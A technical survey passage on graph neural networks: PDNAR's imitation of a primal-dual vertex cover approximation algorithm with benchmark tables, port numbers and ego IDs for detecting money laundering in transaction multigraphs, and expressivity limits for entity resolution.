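The experiments on breadth-first search, depth-first search and Bellman–Ford used the formula for the infinite-width limit in place of trained perceptrons. The network executed each algorithm perfectly on 100 random graphs of two to seven nodes. This confirms that the instructions are correct but does not test training. None of these algorithms is an approximation algorithm, so the experiments do not show how many perceptrons a vertex cover algorithm would need.

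### Imitating a vertex cover algorithm

He and Vitercik trained a network to directly imitate an approximation algorithm for vertex cover that Khuller, Vishkin and Young published in 1994. Their architecture, PDNAR (primal-dual neural algorithmic reasoning), is an example of neural algorithmic reasoning, in which a network learns to reproduce the intermediate results of a classical algorithm.

The 1994 algorithm builds an edge packing in which each node offers the same amount to each of its edges, as in Åstrand and Suomela's algorithm without port numbers. A node joins the cover once at most a fraction ε of its capacity is left, so the approximation ratio is 2/(1 − ε).

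PDNAR closely follows this algorithm's structure. It represents the input as a bipartite graph, with one node for each original node and one for each edge. In each step, each edge takes the minimum of the messages from its two endpoints, and each endpoint then sums its edges' increases. The inputs are the logarithms of the remaining capacity and degree, so a network can calculate an offer by subtraction instead of division. He and Vitercik prove that some setting of the weights reproduces the algorithm exactly.

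Training uses two kinds of labels. After each step, the network has to predict which nodes have joined the cover, how much capacity each node has left and how much each edge's weight has risen. After the last step, it is also trained to match an optimal cover computed by an integer programming solver. Half the time, the next step starts from the algorithm's correct values instead of the network's own predictions, so that early mistakes do not affect the rest of the example.

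The networks were trained on graphs with 16 nodes. The table gives the total cost of their covers divided by the total cost of the algorithm's covers, so values below 1 mean the network did better.

| Network | 16 nodes | 128 nodes | 1,024 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDNAR | 0.943 | 0.958 | 0.957 |
| PDNAR without optimal covers | 0.995 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| PDNAR without the algorithm's steps | 1.142 | 1.099 | 1.095 |
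| PDNAR with mean aggregation | 1.031 | 1.107 | 1.126 |
| Standard network trained on the algorithm's steps | 0.998 | 1.002 | 1.018 |
| GIN trained on optimal covers | 0.987 | 1.087 | 1.116 |

PDNAR matched the algorithm almost exactly when its only labels were the algorithm's steps, even on graphs 64 times larger than its training graphs. When the labels also included optimal covers, its results were about 4% better than the algorithm's. With optimal covers alone, it did worse than the algorithm at every size, so an architecture that fits the algorithm is not enough without examples of the algorithm's steps. PDNAR also lost its advantage when it used the mean for aggregation.

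PDNAR also did at least as well as the algorithm on kinds of graph it had not trained on, though its lead was sometimes very small. On 1,024-node graphs in which each pair of nodes is joined independently at random, the total weight of its covers was 0.7% lower. He and Vitercik tested PDNAR in the same way on two related problems, set cover and hitting set. At the largest size, the total weight of PDNAR's solutions was 8.7% lower than the algorithm's for set cover but 2.7% higher for hitting set.

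### How good are the learned covers?

The figures in the table compare the network with the algorithm, not with the optimum, so they are not approximation ratios. If the algorithm's covers weighed 10% more than the optimum, a figure of 0.957 would mean that PDNAR's covers weighed about 5% more than the optimum. A network that finds lighter covers than the algorithm is not executing it exactly, so the algorithm's guarantee of 2/(1 − ε) does not automatically apply.

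The figures also don't show how well PDNAR would do on independent set. In the test graphs with independently random edges, an optimal vertex cover contains about 80% of the nodes, so a cover 5% larger leaves an independent set 20% smaller than the largest.

PDNAR repeats the same step until the cover is complete, up to as many times as there are nodes. If some edges are still uncovered at the end, a greedy procedure adds nodes one at a time, although He and Vitercik report that this is rarely necessary. For hitting set, PDNAR also has an extra node joined to all the sets, so information can cross the whole graph in two steps. The limits for networks with a fixed number of layers therefore do not apply to PDNAR.

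The symmetry argument still applies. On an even cycle where all nodes have the same cost, either all the nodes join the cover, or none do and the greedy procedure has to build the whole cover. Training can't change this, so PDNAR improves on the algorithm on typical graphs but not in the worst case.

He and Vitercik also combined PDNAR with search by giving its covers to Gurobi, a commercial solver, as starting points. On graphs with 500 nodes, Gurobi took an average of 79.0 seconds to find an optimal cover without a starting point, 76.7 with the classical algorithm's cover and 72.6 with PDNAR's. On graphs with 750 nodes, it took 299.0 seconds without a starting point and 292.9 with PDNAR's cover, a difference well within the variation between runs. The final cover is optimal because Gurobi searches for it, so these results show only that the network can shorten Gurobi's search somewhat.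 Other learned solvers include search from the start, such as one by Li, Chen and Koltun from 2018 that combines a graph network with tree search.

### Port numbers in transaction networks

Port numbers have found a practical use in detecting financial crime. Egressy, von Niederhäusern and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Powerful Graph Neural Networks for Directed Multigraphs*, studied networks of accounts in which each edge is a payment, so two accounts can have many edges between them. They added three features to standard graph networks:

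- **Reverse messages.** Information also travels from the receiver of a payment to the sender, separately from the forward messages.
- **Port numbers.** Each account numbers the accounts it receives payments from and those it pays. All payments from the same sender have the same incoming number.
- **Centre marks.** The network runs once for each account it has to classify and marks that account with a 1. Egressy and colleagues call these marks ego IDs.

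They prove that the combination can detect any pattern of payments. Starting from the marked account, the network can give every other account a unique name, such as the port numbers along a path to that account.

Marking nodes does not help with problems that require symmetry breaking. On the symmetric six-cycle, marking a node distinguishes it from the other five in that run. But each node takes its answer from the run in which it is marked, and these six runs are identical apart from a rotation. All six nodes therefore get the same answer, so the network cannot find a maximal independent set.

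On artificial pattern-detection tasks, port numbers were useful mainly in combination with the other features. Egressy and colleagues measured success by the F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases detected, and has a maximum of 100. For detecting directed cycles of length 4, GIN scored 50.8 alone, 42.7 with port numbers and 97.5 with all three features. For a pattern in which money leaves one account, passes through several others and arrives at a single account, the scores were 69.3, 68.0 and 97.4, in the same order. Random unique identifiers could not replace port numbers and centre marks in these experiments, although they are enough in theory.

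On financial data, port numbers made a large difference even on their own. The table gives F1 scores for two simulated money-laundering datasets and a real dataset of phishing accounts on the Ethereum blockchain.

| Network | Laundering, more frequent | Laundering, less frequent | Phishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | 28.7 | 7.9 | 26.9 |
| GIN with port numbers | 54.9 | 21.4 | 33.0 |
| GIN with reverse messages | 46.8 | 16.0 | 36.9 |
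| GIN with both | 56.9 | 23.8 | 42.5 |
| GIN with both and centre marks | 57.2 | 22.1 | 42.9 |

The networks for money laundering had a fixed depth of only two layers and used no search. Port numbers did not always help. On a larger dataset with infrequent laundering, adding them to reverse messages lowered the average score from 14.0 to 11.4, though scores varied widely between runs.

These gains might not come from symmetry breaking, because the port numbers carry information about the payments. Egressy and colleagues number the accounts by the time of the first payment, so the numbers reflect the order of events. The highest incoming port number also equals the number of different senders, which a network with maximum aggregation can obtain directly. Without port numbers, it is hard to tell whether ten payments came from one sender or from ten different senders.

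*MEGA* (Bilgi and Atasu, 2024) gives the network information about senders without using port numbers. The network first combines all the payments from each sender and then combines the results across senders, so it can find the sender who paid the most in total, even if another sender made the largest single payment. On money-laundering and phishing data, it matched or surpassed the best earlier methods. This suggests that grouping payments by sender accounts for much of the benefit of port numbers. In a graph with at most one edge between any two nodes, there is nothing to group, and the network cannot break ties as it could with port numbers.

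Bilgi and Atasu also object that port numbers make predictions depend on the order of the data. Egressy and colleagues had pointed out that this does not happen if the timestamps determine the numbering uniquely. Port numbers are still used, for example by the detector in *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering* (2026), which takes the logarithm of a payment's rank among the edges at an account and passes messages in both directions.

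### When port numbers are unnecessary

Egressy and colleagues' three features are enough for any pattern, but many tasks need fewer. Ganesan (2026), in *A Tight Expressivity Hierarchy for GNN-Based Entity Resolution in Master Data Management*, works out which ones are needed to find duplicate records in a database. The graph has a node for each record and a node for each attribute value, such as an email address, with edges from records to their values.

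Two layers with reverse messages can flag every record that shares at least one value with another record of the same type, because each value can check whether at least two such records point to it. The network needs port numbers only if a record can have several edges to the same value. To flag records that share at least two values with the same other record, the network needs four layers and centre marks. Port numbers are not needed for this task and cannot replace the marks.

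Port numbers do not help with two shared values. Suppose four records each have one email address and one phone number. In one database, records 1 and 2 share both values, and so do records 3 and 4. In the other, records 1 and 2 share an email address, 2 and 3 a phone number, 3 and 4 an email address, and 4 and 1 a phone number. The first database's graph consists of two cycles of length 4, and the second's is a single cycle of length 8. With suitable port numbers, the long cycle is still a lift of a short one, so without marks the network gives the same answers for both databases, even though only the first contains duplicates.

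Port numbers can be completely uninformative in directed cycles. Ganesan compares two directed cycles of length ℓ with one of length 2ℓ. Every node has one incoming and one outgoing edge, so all port numbers are 1 and can't help tell the two graphs apart, whereas some numberings of undirected cycles can.

Ganesan checked these results on a computer without training any networks. For each impossibility result, he drew 100 sets of random weights, and the outputs on the two graphs were always identical, as the proofs require. For the positive results, he built networks by hand that gave the right answers, which shows that suitable weights exist. In preliminary tests of the deeper constructions, networks with the necessary features but random weights produced no visible difference in output between the two graphs.

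He also ran preliminary training experiments on random graphs with 60 records and some planted duplicates. Networks without centre marks partly succeeded at finding records that shared several values, although no such network can solve this task on all graphs. They relied on side effects of planting the duplicates, such as unusual degrees. A good test score is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned the intended algorithm, unless the test graphs are designed so that these side effects do not reveal the answer.
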